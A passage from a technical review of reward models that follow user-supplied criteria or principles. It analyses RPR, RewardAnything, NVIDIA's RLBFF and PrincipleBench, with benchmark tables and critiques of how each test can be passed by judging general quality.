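The fine-tuned model did better than its base with criteria written after the vote, but not with guessed criteria. A developer who doesn't know what users want therefore gains little from a reward model that is better at following instructions. The criteria written after the vote partly reveal the vote, so the score of 0.909 measures how well the model follows a criterion, not how well it would predict new users' votes.

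### Which training data helped

Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral RM on four data mixtures to find out which training data mattered. The Preference Collection was used to train Prometheus 2 to compare responses. The Multifaceted Collection, the training counterpart of Multifaceted Bench, has several system prompts for each user prompt, so it can also supply comparisons that depend on the context. An asterisk marks a test that resembles part of the training data.

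| Training data | RPR criteria | RPR scenarios | Preference Bench | Multifaceted Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Mistral RM) | 0.867 | 0.749 | 0.915 | 0.679 | 0.833 |
| Preference Collection | 0.908 | 0.798 | 0.976* | 0.641 | 0.870 |
| Preference and Multifaceted Collections, UltraFeedback | 0.931 | 0.861 | 0.961* | 0.847* | 0.862 |
| RPR, UltraFeedback (Mistral CARM) | 0.985* | 0.962* | 0.919 | 0.787 | 0.871 |
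| All four | 0.983* | 0.962* | 0.965* | 0.863* | 0.874 |

The model trained only on the Preference Collection improved on RPR but got worse at Multifaceted Bench, where it made about 35 more errors on 918 pairs. Training on criteria that mostly agree with general quality may have strengthened both the model's use of short criteria and its reliance on general quality. That reliance would matter more on Multifaceted Bench, where Mistral RM scored only 0.516 without the system prompt. The difference in format between rubrics and system prompts is another possible explanation, and a drop of this size in a single training run could partly be chance.

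The model in the third row was trained without RPR data, yet it reaches 0.931 on criteria and 0.861 on scenarios. Mistral CARM likewise improved on Multifaceted Bench without training on its data. Since two datasets built separately by different groups each helped with the other's test, the models must have learnt something more general than patterns specific to one dataset. Adding the Preference Collection to a mixture that contained reversals did no visible harm, though the last model also trained for longer, on about 60,000 comparisons.

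None of these runs isolates the effect of the reversal, because the mixtures also differ in their prompts, responses and types of context. A cleaner experiment would train two models on the same RPR responses, one with a randomly chosen criterion for each pair, as Mistral CARM did, and the other with only the criterion that favours the generically better response. If the second model followed criteria nearly as well, most of the benefit would come from seeing well-written criteria, and the balance would matter less.

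Pitis and colleagues repeated the main experiment with a 2-billion-parameter reward model based on Gemma. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 0.761 to 0.968 on RPR criteria, from 0.655 to 0.909 on RPR scenarios and from 0.597 to 0.681 on Multifaceted Bench. The fine-tuned Gemma model was better than the untrained Mistral RM at both forms of RPR, which means much of the larger model's initial weakness was not due to a lack of capacity. On Preference Bench, however, the Gemma model's accuracy fell slightly, from 0.861 to 0.849.

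### A coarse reading of the criterion is often enough

RPR requires a model to use the criterion, but not necessarily to understand it in detail. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that, to avoid ambiguous labels, they made the right answer "rather 'easy'" to find once the criterion is known. GPT-4 wrote each response to satisfy a particular criterion, and the response often shares words with that criterion. In the pizza example, a model can choose response B just by matching the word "economic" in the criterion to the same word in the response.

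Later work gives an idea of how coarse a reading can succeed. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, reused RPR to train ten scoring heads on a frozen reward model. A scoring head is a final layer that turns the model's internal features into a score, and each head weighs those features in one fixed way. They tested the heads on 699 comparisons in nine categories of criterion. Two of the heads are almost mirror images:

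| Category | Head 4 | Head 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 100% | 28% |
| Factual accuracy | 96% | 31% |
| Scientific rigour | 95% | 21% |
| Pedagogical effectiveness | 68% | 60% |
| User-friendliness | 57% | 73% |
| Creativity | 33% | 90% |
| Storytelling | 35% | 88% |
| Linguistic creativity | 28% | 95% |
| Humour | 35% | 95% |

Using head 4 for the first four categories and head 8 for the other five gives an average accuracy of 89%. A model that used the criterion only to decide whether to favour a factual or an expressive response could therefore do very well on these comparisons. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the two heads were chosen using the same results. Shen and colleagues also put the criterion in front of the prompt, so the heads may have made some use of its wording. But a head that relied heavily on that wording would not be wrong about humour two times out of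 three.

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in five of the categories. The method combines 100 fixed heads, using only five labelled comparisons from a category to set how much each head counts. With a 2-billion-parameter reward model, average accuracy was 0.900, compared with 0.714 for a single trained head. Even heads with random weights reached 0.848 when combined this way. The combinations for humour, storytelling and linguistic creativity were also very similar, with correlations of about 0.87.

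Mistral CARM's 0.985 on the full test set is well above what the two heads achieve, so it probably uses more than the broad type of criterion. But RPR has few items that would show how much more. Two criteria from the same category, such as two kinds of humour, would be a harder test. The dataset is also mostly in English and has only single-turn conversations. Its labels come from GPT-4 Turbo, although Shen and colleagues describe it as human-labelled. Pitis and colleagues call for data from real people.

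### Harder tests with balanced preferences

Each RPR comparison comes with one criterion, which is always relevant. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models find the relevant part of a long user profile. Each profile contains about 200 value statements, based on answers to the World Values Survey, and four style preferences. The profile determines which of two responses is right, as the criterion does in RPR.

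Models chose correctly more than 99% of the time when given only the relevant statements, but even the best stayed below 75% when given the full profile. The first figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when given those statements. The second shows that a model can follow a short principle almost perfectly and still fail to apply it when it is one of many. When a user's values and style preferences favoured different responses, the models tended to choose the one that matched the style preferences.

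Another benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), uses pairs of responses that human raters confirmed are equally good overall, instead of reversing the preference. The two responses differ only in how well they meet one user's needs. Current reward models struggle with this benchmark too.

*RMGAP* extends the reversal from two responses to four, each with a matching prompt. A model that ignored the differences between the prompts would be right in exactly half of the pairwise comparisons and would pick the best of the four responses 25% of the time. The best of 24 reward models picked it only 49.3% of the time. The responses differ clearly in style, but the prompts often describe a situation, such as a safety workshop for teenagers, from which the model must infer the suitable style. This resembles the scenario form of RPR, which was harder than the criterion form for every model that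 Pitis and colleagues tested.

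## RewardAnything: many principles and ranked lists of responses

Each item in RPR has two responses and two criteria. In June 2025, Yu and colleagues instead trained a reward model on lists of about ten responses, with a single principle for each list. Their model, RewardAnything, is generative and has 8 billion parameters, built on Qwen3-8B. Given a principle, a prompt and the whole list, it writes out its reasoning, scores every response from 1 to 5 and ranks the responses from best to worst.

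The principles come from a hand-compiled set of 200 in five categories: content, structure, tone, logic and style. One is to give relevant examples, and another is to use clear language without jargon. Yu and colleagues used 150 principles for training and kept the other 50 for a benchmark, RABench, so every principle in the benchmark is new to the model.

### Each list has only one principle

Yu and colleagues built the ranked lists in three steps:

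1. For each combination of a principle and a prompt, ten language models each wrote a response, with an instruction to follow the principle.
2. Four judge models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored and ranked the responses by how well they followed the principle.
3. An algorithm searched each judge's ranking for the longest sequence of responses whose order enough of the judges supported, such as three out of four. The longest sequence it found became the core of the consensus ranking.

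The algorithm puts any remaining responses at the end of the ranking. A good response that the judges disagree about can therefore rank below responses that all four considered poor. The training set has about 4,000 lists, equivalent to 173,000 pairs.

On their project page, Yu and colleagues argue that "be concise" and "be detailed" should lead to different rankings of the same responses. But the training data, as they describe it, never ranks the same list under two principles, because the ten models wrote new responses for every combination of principle and prompt. The data therefore does not force a model to read the principle, whereas RPR's data does.

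The responses can also reveal the principle. In the printed example, the principle requires gentle teasing and the prompt is a request for the perfect way to steal a PlayStation. Three of the four responses open with a joke, and the fourth is a plain refusal with legal alternatives. RewardAnything receives the whole list at once, so it could in theory infer from the jokes that the principle required humour.

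In this example, the model's scores went against general quality. It gave 1 out of 5 to the refusal and 2 to a response that jokes and then starts listing tools for the theft. Its written reasoning begins by restating the principle, which suggests that it read the principle, but one example with such revealing responses is weak evidence.

### A reward that depends on the size of the error

RewardAnything was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. For each list of responses, the model wrote 20 evaluations, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. Format accounted for 15% of the reward and agreement with the consensus for 85%. The agreement part combined the order of the responses, the closeness of each score, the overall spread of the scores and a penalty for reversed pairs.

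The penalty for putting two responses in the wrong order depends on the gap between their consensus scores. Suppose the consensus gives response A a score of 5, B a 2 and C a 1. The ranking B, A, C swaps A and B, whose scores differ by 3 points, and the ranking A, C, B swaps B and C, whose scores differ by 1. Counting the swapped pairs would penalize both rankings equally, but a penalty proportional to the gap would be three times as large for the first.

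This weighting makes sense for ranking, but it may reduce the penalty for collapse. The models that Yu and colleagues list range from the very small Gemma 3 1B to GPT-4.1. The largest gaps are probably between responses from weak and strong models, and a reward model can get many of those pairs right without the principle. The close pairs, where the principle may matter more, count for less. SALMON's rule that the largest gap decides the label had a similar drawback.

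### RABench and its human check

Yu and colleagues built RABench in the same way, with prompts from RewardBench, but also had two human annotators judge whether each consensus ranking reflected the principle. The benchmark includes only the 1,002 rankings that both accepted, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

The annotators agreed with each other 89% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

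κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply that the annotators would have agreed about 74% of the time by chance, because they accepted most rankings. If both were equally strict, each accepted about 85%, and about a fifth of the rankings failed the check. No human checked the training lists, so at least one annotator may have rejected a similar share of them if asked. The check was also fairly lenient, since approving a proposed ranking is easier than producing the same one independently.

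The table shows accuracy on pairs and Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, accuracy should equal (1 + τ)/2, and the last column gives that value.

| Model | Accuracy | Kendall's τ | Accuracy implied by τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 63.0% | 0.261 | 63.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.3% | 0.310 | 65.5% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 64.8% | 0.295 | 64.8% |
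| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 0.530 | 76.5% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 71.4% | 0.429 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% | 0.601 | 80.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% | 0.615 | 80.7% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% | 0.653 | 82.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 0.649 | 82.5% |

RewardAnything does about as well as GPT-4.1, impressive for a model with 8 billion parameters. However, GPT-4.1 was one of the four judges behind the answer key, and RewardAnything trained on labels from the same four judges. Both therefore had an advantage over models that rank responses differently from those judges.

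The last column also suggests that part of RewardAnything's improvement over Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, is in formatting its answers correctly. Accuracy rose by 10.6 points, but τ implies a rise of only about 6. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the two general models that reason before they answer, and both have a much lower accuracy than τ implies. They may have sometimes failed to produce a valid ranking, which would count as an error when calculating accuracy but be left out of τ.

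### How well a blind model does

A model that ignores the principle can do well on RABench if the better writers are also better at following principles. Yu and colleagues trained and tested a version of RewardAnything without principles, and it was right on 67.4% of pairs, compared with 81.9% for the full model. The version without principles therefore achieved more than half of the full model's advantage over chance.

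| Domain | Without principles | With principles | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 71.4% | 81.6% | 73.6% |
| Code | 57.5% | 81.9% | 64.3% |
| Safety | 75.6% | 84.4% | 82.6% |
| Maths | 68.2% | 79.6% | 66.7% |

The 14.5-point difference is much larger than the 0.1 points that Prometheus 2 lost on Preference Bench when Pitis and colleagues deleted the criteria. Principles matter on RABench, especially for code. But on safety, FsfairX, an ordinary reward model, comes within two points of RewardAnything, so general quality evidently predicts most of the safety rankings.

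The best possible blind model might score higher than 67.4%, since FsfairX reached 71.4% overall. The run without principles tests only the effect of removing them from training. Yu and colleagues did not delete the principle from the trained model's input or have the model rank the same RABench responses under a different principle.

In other runs, the training method mattered as much as the principles. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data, with the principles included, gave an accuracy of 62.3%, lower than both the run without principles and the untrained Qwen3-8B. Yu and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. Another possible reason is that the training examples contain scores and rankings but no reasoning, so the fine-tuned model may have stopped reasoning before it answered. When Yu and colleagues turned off reasoning in the finished model, its accuracy fell to 73.9%.

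### Swapping accuracy for length

The strongest evidence that RewardAnything uses the principle it is given comes from an experiment on another benchmark, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024). It has 1,327 prompts, each with a correct and a wrong response. For safety prompts, the wrong response is either a harmful answer or a needless refusal. GPT-4o rewrote the responses so that each exists in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

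Pairing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "Easy" comparisons, the correct response is more elaborate in style. In the three "Normal" ones, both have the same style, and in the three "Hard" ones, the wrong response is more elaborate. Ordinary reward models often fail the Hard comparisons. In one example, a model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.66 to a longer version with a factual error.

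Yu and colleagues ran a swap test on this benchmark, giving RewardAnything eight principles. The first five vary the priority of length and accuracy, and the last three vary how clearly the principle states its aims. The table shows the percentage of times the model chose the correct response.

| Principle | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 82.6 | 50.4 | 20.5 | 62.1 |
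| Length first, accuracy if lengths are similar | 85.7 | 54.2 | 25.8 | 59.9 |
| Length and accuracy equally | 89.2 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 28.5 |
| Accuracy first, length if accuracy is equal | 89.1 | 85.2 | 81.6 | 7.5 |
| Accuracy only | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.5 | 4.1 |
| "Good responses are preferred" | 90.9 | 82.3 | 75.0 | 15.9 |
| Accurate and detailed | 87.1 | 74.5 | 65.8 | 21.3 |
| Accuracy first, with explicit rules | 91.8 | 84.4 | 77.9 | 13.9 |

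Accuracy on Hard fell from 82.5% to 20.5% when the principle changed from accuracy only to length only, so at least 62% of the model's preferences on those pairs must have changed.

The model also followed a principle that conflicts with quality. The principle "Good responses are preferred" gives almost no guidance, so its row shows roughly how the model judges general quality. The model chose the correct response in 75.0% of Hard pairs under that principle, but the wrong one in 79.5% under the length-only principle.

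Based on the average lengths that Liu and colleagues report, a model that always chose the longer response would score about 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and close to 0% on Hard. RewardAnything scored 50.4% on Normal, almost exactly this target, so it had nearly stopped taking correctness into account. It still chose the less elaborate response in 17.4% of Easy pairs and 20.5% of Hard ones. If a remaining preference for correct answers had caused these choices, they would be much rarer on Easy than on Hard, because the longer response in Easy pairs is usually the correct one. Most of them probably come from misjudging length, or from pairs in which the less elaborate response is longer.

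The model was worse at combining two aims. Under "length first", correctness should decide whenever the two responses are similar in length. On Normal pairs, correct and wrong responses have similar average lengths, yet accuracy was only 54.2%. Individual lengths vary more than the averages, so it is unclear what accuracy a model that followed the principle would reach. Still, the model seems to have mostly ignored the second half of the principle.

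Yu and colleagues were surprised that "accurate and detailed" gave worse results than the vague principle, and suggest that listing aims without priorities confuses the model. A simpler explanation is that the model followed the principle. Detail favours the wrong response in every Hard pair, and the scores are similar to those for the principle that weights length and accuracy equally. The answer key rewards only correctness, so following a principle that also rewards detail lowers the score.

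The principle with explicit rules is harder to explain this way. It always ranks a correct, concise response above an incorrect, detailed one, which is the right order for most Hard pairs. The model still scored 77.9% on Hard, compared with 82.5% with the accuracy-only principle. The rules also mention detail and formatting as tie-breakers, which may have led the model to give them more weight than the rules allow.

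### What the swap leaves open

None of the eight principles calls for short responses. Ordinary reward models already tend to prefer long ones, so "length only" matches a tendency they already have. Liu and colleagues found that FsfairX, without being told to favor length, chose a correct concise answer over a wrong detailed one in only 3.8% of chat comparisons. Asking for the shortest response would be a harder test, because on Easy pairs the model would have to override both its preference for correct answers and any preference for length.

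The experiment also doesn't show that training on ranked lists taught the model to follow principles, because Yu and colleagues varied the principle only for RewardAnything. In the main RM-Bench comparison, every model received a principle that put accuracy first. With that principle, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 76.4% on Easy and 74.4% on Hard, so it already showed almost no preference for elaborate answers. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scored 89.3% on Easy but only 52.6% on Hard with the same principle.

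Yu and colleagues did not systematically test rewordings of a principle either, which they name as a limitation. A 62-point change in accuracy is too large for wording alone to explain, especially as scores under the two principles that put accuracy first or made it the only criterion differ by less than a point on Hard. But individual rankings may be less stable than these averages. On *RMGAP*, a large Qwen3 model was only 16% consistent across paraphrases when it ranked whole lists, compared with 40% when it scored the responses one at a time.

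The RM-Bench score that Yu and colleagues reported for RewardAnything, 86.4%, was also too high. *RLBFF*, by Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025), showed that this score was averaged over prompts, while the benchmark averages over its four domains. The corrected score is 83.1%, slightly below the 83.9% of a rival reward model with 32 billion parameters. *RLBFF* also reports that RewardAnything scores 73.5% on PrincipleBench and 62.6% on JudgeBench, with a bias towards the first response. The averaging error matters little for the swap test, which compares the model with itself.

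### Training an assistant with one principle

In a final experiment, Yu and colleagues used RewardAnything to train Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts. Under the principle they used, safety came first, but responses were also supposed to be warm, humorous and helpful, and to avoid refusing harmless requests. For comparison, they also trained Qwen3-8B on the same prompts with a Skywork reward model.

The assistant trained with RewardAnything refused slightly fewer safe requests on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that look alike, and still refused most of the unsafe ones. Its refusals more often offered sympathy and alternatives. For instance, when a user asked how to slash an ex-partner's tyres, it acknowledged the user's anger and suggested professional help.

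This behaviour fits the principle, but RewardAnything and the Skywork model differ in many ways besides access to a principle. Training a second assistant using RewardAnything with a principle that asks for brief, formal refusals would show how much of the behaviour comes from the text of the principle.

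## NVIDIA's flexible-principle models: principles taken from human feedback

Language models supplied the labels for RewardAnything. In *RLBFF*, published in September 2025, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA took both the principles and the labels from people instead. Human raters had written paragraphs about what was good and bad in a set of responses. A language model turned each paragraph into short principles, each with a "yes" or "no" for whether the response met it. Wang and colleagues call this binary flexible feedback, because the answer is always yes or no but the principle can be anything a rater thought worth mentioning.

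The researchers trained two reward models on these judgments. The scalar model starts from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and answers immediately with one word. The generative model starts from Qwen3-32B and reasons before it answers, which makes it about a hundred times slower. Both judge one response at a time, so their training data contains no pairs of responses.

### From a paragraph of feedback to a yes or no

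The feedback comes from HelpSteer3, a public NVIDIA dataset. The part used here has 40,821 prompts with two responses each, and up to three raters wrote 50 to 250 words about each response. In the paper's example, a response fixes a bug in a user's code. The rater writes that it resolves the issue and supplies the complete corrected program, but would be better with a comment on the changed line. The response therefore gets a "yes" for resolving the issue and a "no" for including inline comments.

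The extraction had five steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3 listed the principles in a piece of feedback, quoted the passage behind each one and answered "yes", "no" or "partially".
2. A string-matching program checked each quotation against the feedback, with some tolerance for paraphrase, and rejected 2.2% of the principles. In early trials without quotations, the model had often invented principles.
3. The researchers removed the principle "helpfulness", which made up 4.5% of the raw total.
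4. They removed the 13.8% of principles with the answer "partially", which could mean anything from 10% to 90%.
5. They kept a principle only if each of the other raters had named a similar one. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, measured the similarity, so "correctness" could match "accuracy of information".

The last step reduced the principles from about 1.2 million to 100,000, or 33,000 when matching principles from the three raters are counted once. These 33,000 examples contain 1,414 distinct principles. More than half are a single word, such as "clarity", and a few are prohibitions, such as "avoidance of repetition".

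"Helpfulness" came up so often because every piece of feedback in the dataset opens by rating how helpful the response is. It means generic quality, so a model could learn to judge it without learning anything about principles. It made up 4.5% of the data, so leaving it in would probably have had little effect. Removing it also has a drawback: the model never trains on a principle that stands for overall quality, as the general contexts did for Mistral CARM.

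The consensus filter probably has the opposite effect. Three raters are most likely to notice the same thing when it is conspicuous, such as a wrong answer, and conspicuous faults also tend to decide which response is better overall. A preference that only one rater mentions is more likely to conflict with general quality, and the filter discards it. Wang and colleagues accepted losing many correct principles to avoid training on one person's opinion.

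Three volunteers then compared 126 extracted judgments with the original feedback, and their majority verdict agreed with 112 of them (88.9%). If one in nine labels is also wrong in the final dataset, the noise is about as high as in the first section's example, where it removed more than half the benefit of reading the principle.

### A score from one word

The reward is the log-odds that the response meets the principle:

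r(x, y, p) = ln P(Yes) − ln P(No)

In the model card for the released scalar model, NVIDIA (2025) gives the example "What is 1+1?" with the principle "correctness". The answer "1+1=2" gets a reward of 4.875, which corresponds to a 99.2% chance of "Yes" if the model has to choose between "Yes" and "No". The answer "1+1=3" gets −4.875.

The arithmetic example doesn't reveal whether the model used the word "correctness", because the first answer is better by nearly any standard.

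### When the same response gets both answers

The longer answer about vaccines from the first section should get a "Yes" for accuracy and a "No" for brevity. These two examples are the single-response counterpart of a reversed pair. A model that ignores the principle has to give the same probability of "Yes" for both, so it can do no better than chance on the two together.

Wang and colleagues don't report how many responses have both a "yes" and a "no", but their figures allow an estimate. Each piece of feedback that survived the filters had 1.27 principles on average, with a standard deviation of 0.543. Since each had at least one, at most 27% had two or more, and the standard deviation implies that at least 22% did. Before the consensus filter, 64.6% of the answers were "yes". If the answers for a response were independent, two of them would differ 46% of the time, and about 11% of responses,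 or roughly 3,000 of 26,000, would have both a "yes" and a "no".

The real number could be higher or lower, because good responses tend to meet several principles at once, but raters also like to balance a strength against a weakness, as in the coding example. Either way, most responses have only one principle, and for those a model can often guess the answer from the response's general quality.

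Even the mixed responses don't fully force a model to match the principle to the response. Suppose a model adds two numbers, one for how good the response is and one for how easy the principle is to meet:

r(x, y, p) = q(x, y) + e(p)

If most responses in the data are accurate and few are brief, e(p) is high for accuracy and low for brevity. The model can then correctly label the long vaccine answer "yes" for accuracy and "no" for brevity without checking either. But when the model compares two responses under the same principle, e(p) cancels and only the difference in q remains. The collapse is complete because the margin is the same for every principle.

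This shortcut fails if the data also contains responses with the opposite pattern. Answer B, which is short and slightly wrong, should get a "no" for accuracy and a "yes" for brevity. Taking a reward above zero as a "yes", the model would need

q(A) + e(accuracy) > 0 and q(B) + e(brevity) > 0

q(A) + e(brevity) < 0 and q(B) + e(accuracy) < 0

Adding the two inequalities in the first line gives q(A) + q(B) + e(accuracy) + e(brevity) > 0. Adding the two in the second line shows that the same sum is less than zero, so no numbers can satisfy all four inequalities. To get all four examples right, the model has to relate the principle to the response.

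Every item in Pitis and colleagues' dataset has this crossed pattern by design. In NVIDIA's data it arises by chance, though the two responses can answer different prompts. With thousands of judgments about clarity and accuracy, some responses will be clear but wrong and others right but unclear. Less common principles will have few or no such crossings, so a model could learn to follow "clarity" and still judge general quality when given a rare principle.

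### Fixing the principle in training or at evaluation

Wang and colleagues compared the scalar model with three controls. The first is the same trained model, given the principle "accuracy of information" throughout the evaluation. The second is trained only on "helpfulness", with responses labelled "yes" if all three raters found them mostly or perfectly helpful and "no" if all three found them slightly helpful or unhelpful. The third is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, trained without a principle on human preferences for the same prompts and responses.

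The table shows accuracy in per cent on RM-Bench, including its Easy and Hard comparisons, and on JudgeBench. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of responses to questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Like RM-Bench, it mostly rewards correctness.

| Scalar model | RM-Bench | Easy | Hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible, principle chosen for each category | 83.6 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 76.3 |
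| Flexible, "accuracy of information" throughout | 81.9 | 85.3 | 79.6 | 70.9 |
| Trained only on "helpfulness" | 79.9 | 85.3 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| Bradley-Terry, no principle | 78.5 | 89.2 | 64.2 | 68.9 |

The flexible model beats the Bradley-Terry model by 5.1 points on RM-Bench and 7.4 on JudgeBench. It is also much less biased toward elaborate answers, since its accuracy drops by only 5 points from Easy to Hard, compared with 25 for the Bradley-Terry model. But most of the RM-Bench gain remains when every category uses the same principle. Choosing a principle for each category adds the other 1.7 points, the only part of the gain that depends on how the model responds to different principles.

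Wang and colleagues suggest that training on many principles helps even a user who wants just one, because the model trained this way scored 81.9 and the model trained only on helpfulness scored 79.9. That may be right, but the first model was scoring responses for accuracy, and the benchmark rewards correctness, so it had an advantage regardless of its broader training. On JudgeBench, it scored half a point lower than the helpfulness model. Training a model only on "accuracy of information" would separate the two explanations.

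NVIDIA's model card also lists an earlier scalar reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward-Multilingual, which doesn't take a principle. It scores 82.4 on RM-Bench, within 1.2 points of the flexible model, and 80.0 on the benchmark's Hard comparisons, within half a point. A reward model evidently doesn't need a principle to resist elaborate wrong answers. The flexible model has a larger lead on JudgeBench, where it scores 76.3 to the earlier model's 69.4.

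### Who chose the principles?

The researchers chose a principle for each test category, and their choices account for much of the difference between the first two rows of the table. For chat, maths and code on RM-Bench, they used "accuracy of facts", "correctness of answer" and "accuracy". All three mean nearly the same as "accuracy of information", and using them raised accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.2 points.

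Safety rose by 4.7 points, from 92.2% to 96.9%, which is about two thirds of the total gain. Here the principles did differ: "safety compliance" for prompts that the assistant should refuse, and "compliance with prompt instructions" for prompts that it should answer. The gain suggests that the model uses the principle, because its scores moved in the right direction when the principle changed. But this choice of principles also gives the model most of the answer. The test measures whether a reward model can tell when a refusal is appropriate, and the principle contains that information, which the Bradley-Terry model had to infer from the prompt.

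The choices for JudgeBench are stranger. For the reasoning questions, the principle was "ethical compliance". Wang and colleagues write that they used the principle that best describes each category, but it is hard to see how this one describes a logic problem. Yet the model got 74.5% of these pairs right with "ethical compliance" and 69.4% with "accuracy of information". If they tried several principles and kept whichever scored best, part of the gain comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores.

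Choosing the principle by category gained 19 pairs on JudgeBench, and the category scores show where they came from:

| Category | Principle chosen | Accuracy with it | With "accuracy of information" | Pairs gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | accuracy | 74.0 | 70.1 | 6 |
| Reasoning | ethical compliance | 74.5 | 69.4 | 5 |
| Maths | correctness of answer | 82.1 | 76.8 | 3 |
| Coding | instruction compliance | 81.0 | 69.1 | 5 |

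Nine of the 19 pairs are in knowledge and maths, where the new principle is almost a rewording of the old one. This is an accidental version of the control that Yuan and colleagues used for LatentGRM. If rewording a principle gains 4 or 5 points, a 5-point gain from an unrelated principle is no evidence that the model understood it. Only the 12-point gain in coding is much larger, and it amounts to five pairs.

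None of these controls gives the model a principle that conflicts with correctness. RewardAnything's length-only test would be easy to repeat on NVIDIA's model, since the weights are public and the model needs to output only one word per response.

### PrincipleBench

Because RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test correctness, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark that also covers other principles. Raters for a related NVIDIA dataset had marked whether each response had any of seven faults, such as incorrect information, repetition or awkward phrasing. The researchers obtained these unpublished marks for data they had never used in training and reworded the faults as principles, so "contains repetitions" became "avoidance of repetition". They kept only judgments on which all three raters agreed, and only pairs in which one response met the principle and the other didn't.

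The resulting benchmark, PrincipleBench, has 487 comparisons, some from conversations with up to ten earlier turns. The number of pairs in each category can be calculated from the percentages, so the table also shows how many more pairs the flexible model got right.

| Principle | Pairs | Flexible scalar model | Bradley-Terry, no principle | Difference in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 32 | 90.6 | 84.4 | +2 |
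| Accuracy | 94 | 89.4 | 91.5 | −2 |
| Relevance | 59 | 94.9 | 89.8 | +3 |
| No repetition | 39 | 100 | 89.7 | +4 |
| Right language | 24 | 87.5 | 83.3 | +1 |
| Essential information | 89 | 92.1 | 88.8 | +3 |
| Prompt requirements | 150 | 90.0 | 90.7 | −1 |
| All | 487 | 91.6 | 89.5 | +10 |

The Bradley-Terry model takes no principle as input but is right on 89.5% of PrincipleBench pairs. Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, an older reward model that also takes no principle, reaches 89.7%. Like Preference Bench, PrincipleBench is therefore a poor test for collapse. Its agreement rate is probably around 0.9, and a completely collapsed model could score within two points of the best.

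This follows from how Wang and colleagues built the benchmark. Each principle is the absence of a fault that generally makes a response worse. No principle requires something that a good response might lack, such as brevity or a joke. Requiring three raters to agree makes the labels more reliable, but it also favours obvious faults, which a model can penalise without being told to.

The pattern across categories is consistent with principles helping a little. Ordinary preference labels probably reward accuracy strongly already, so naming it as the principle adds nothing, and the Bradley-Terry model does slightly better in that category. Repetition matters less to most people, and the flexible model got all 39 of those pairs right when its principle was to avoid repetition. But the numbers are very small. Even on repetition, the difference is four pairs, and if the two models were equally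 good, four disagreements would all favor the same model one time in eight.

The raters' marks could support a much better test. In some pairs, people must have preferred the response with the fault, such as a repetitive answer that is otherwise correct. On a benchmark made only of those pairs, a model that picks the generally better response regardless of the principle would score below chance. Pairs in which each response has a different fault would be even better, because changing the principle would reverse the correct choice.

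### Why the generative models do worse

On PrincipleBench, every generative model scores lower than every scalar model, including the scalar models that are given no principle. The flexible generative model scores only 83.8%, although it beats its scalar counterpart on RM-Bench (86.2% to 83.6%) and JudgeBench (81.4% to 76.3%).

Besides RewardAnything, the comparison includes R3 and RM-R1. R3 is a 14-billion-parameter model trained on rubrics from more than ten datasets. RM-R1 writes its own criteria, so it can't use criteria supplied by a user. Nemotron Super GenRM is an earlier NVIDIA model trained on human preferences.

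| Principle | Flexible generative | Nemotron Super GenRM | RM-R1 | RewardAnything | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 84.4 | 81.2 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 56.3 |
| Accuracy | 84.0 | 80.9 | 73.4 | 61.7 | 66.0 |
| Relevance | 79.7 | 81.4 | 64.4 | 62.7 | 62.7 |
| No repetition | 82.1 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
| Right language | 100 | 62.5 | 50.0 | 87.5 | 41.7 |
| Essential information | 82.0 | 85.4 | 76.4 | 80.9 | 79.8 |
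| Prompt requirements | 84.0 | 82.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 65.3 |
| All | 83.8 | 82.1 | 73.9 | 73.5 | 67.2 |

Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is that developers usually build generative reward models from reasoning models. Training on maths and code teaches these models to prioritise correctness, so their reasoning may focus on it and neglect clarity or repetition. That would be a kind of collapse towards correctness instead of generic quality.

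The scores by principle don't fit this explanation well. A model that judges mainly by correctness should do well when the principle is accuracy, but four of the five models score within about a point of their own average on accuracy, and RewardAnything scores 12 points below its average. RewardAnything also does better on repetition than on accuracy, the reverse of what this explanation predicts. The flexible generative model also scores only 70.8% in science and maths, compared with 89.6% for the scalar version.

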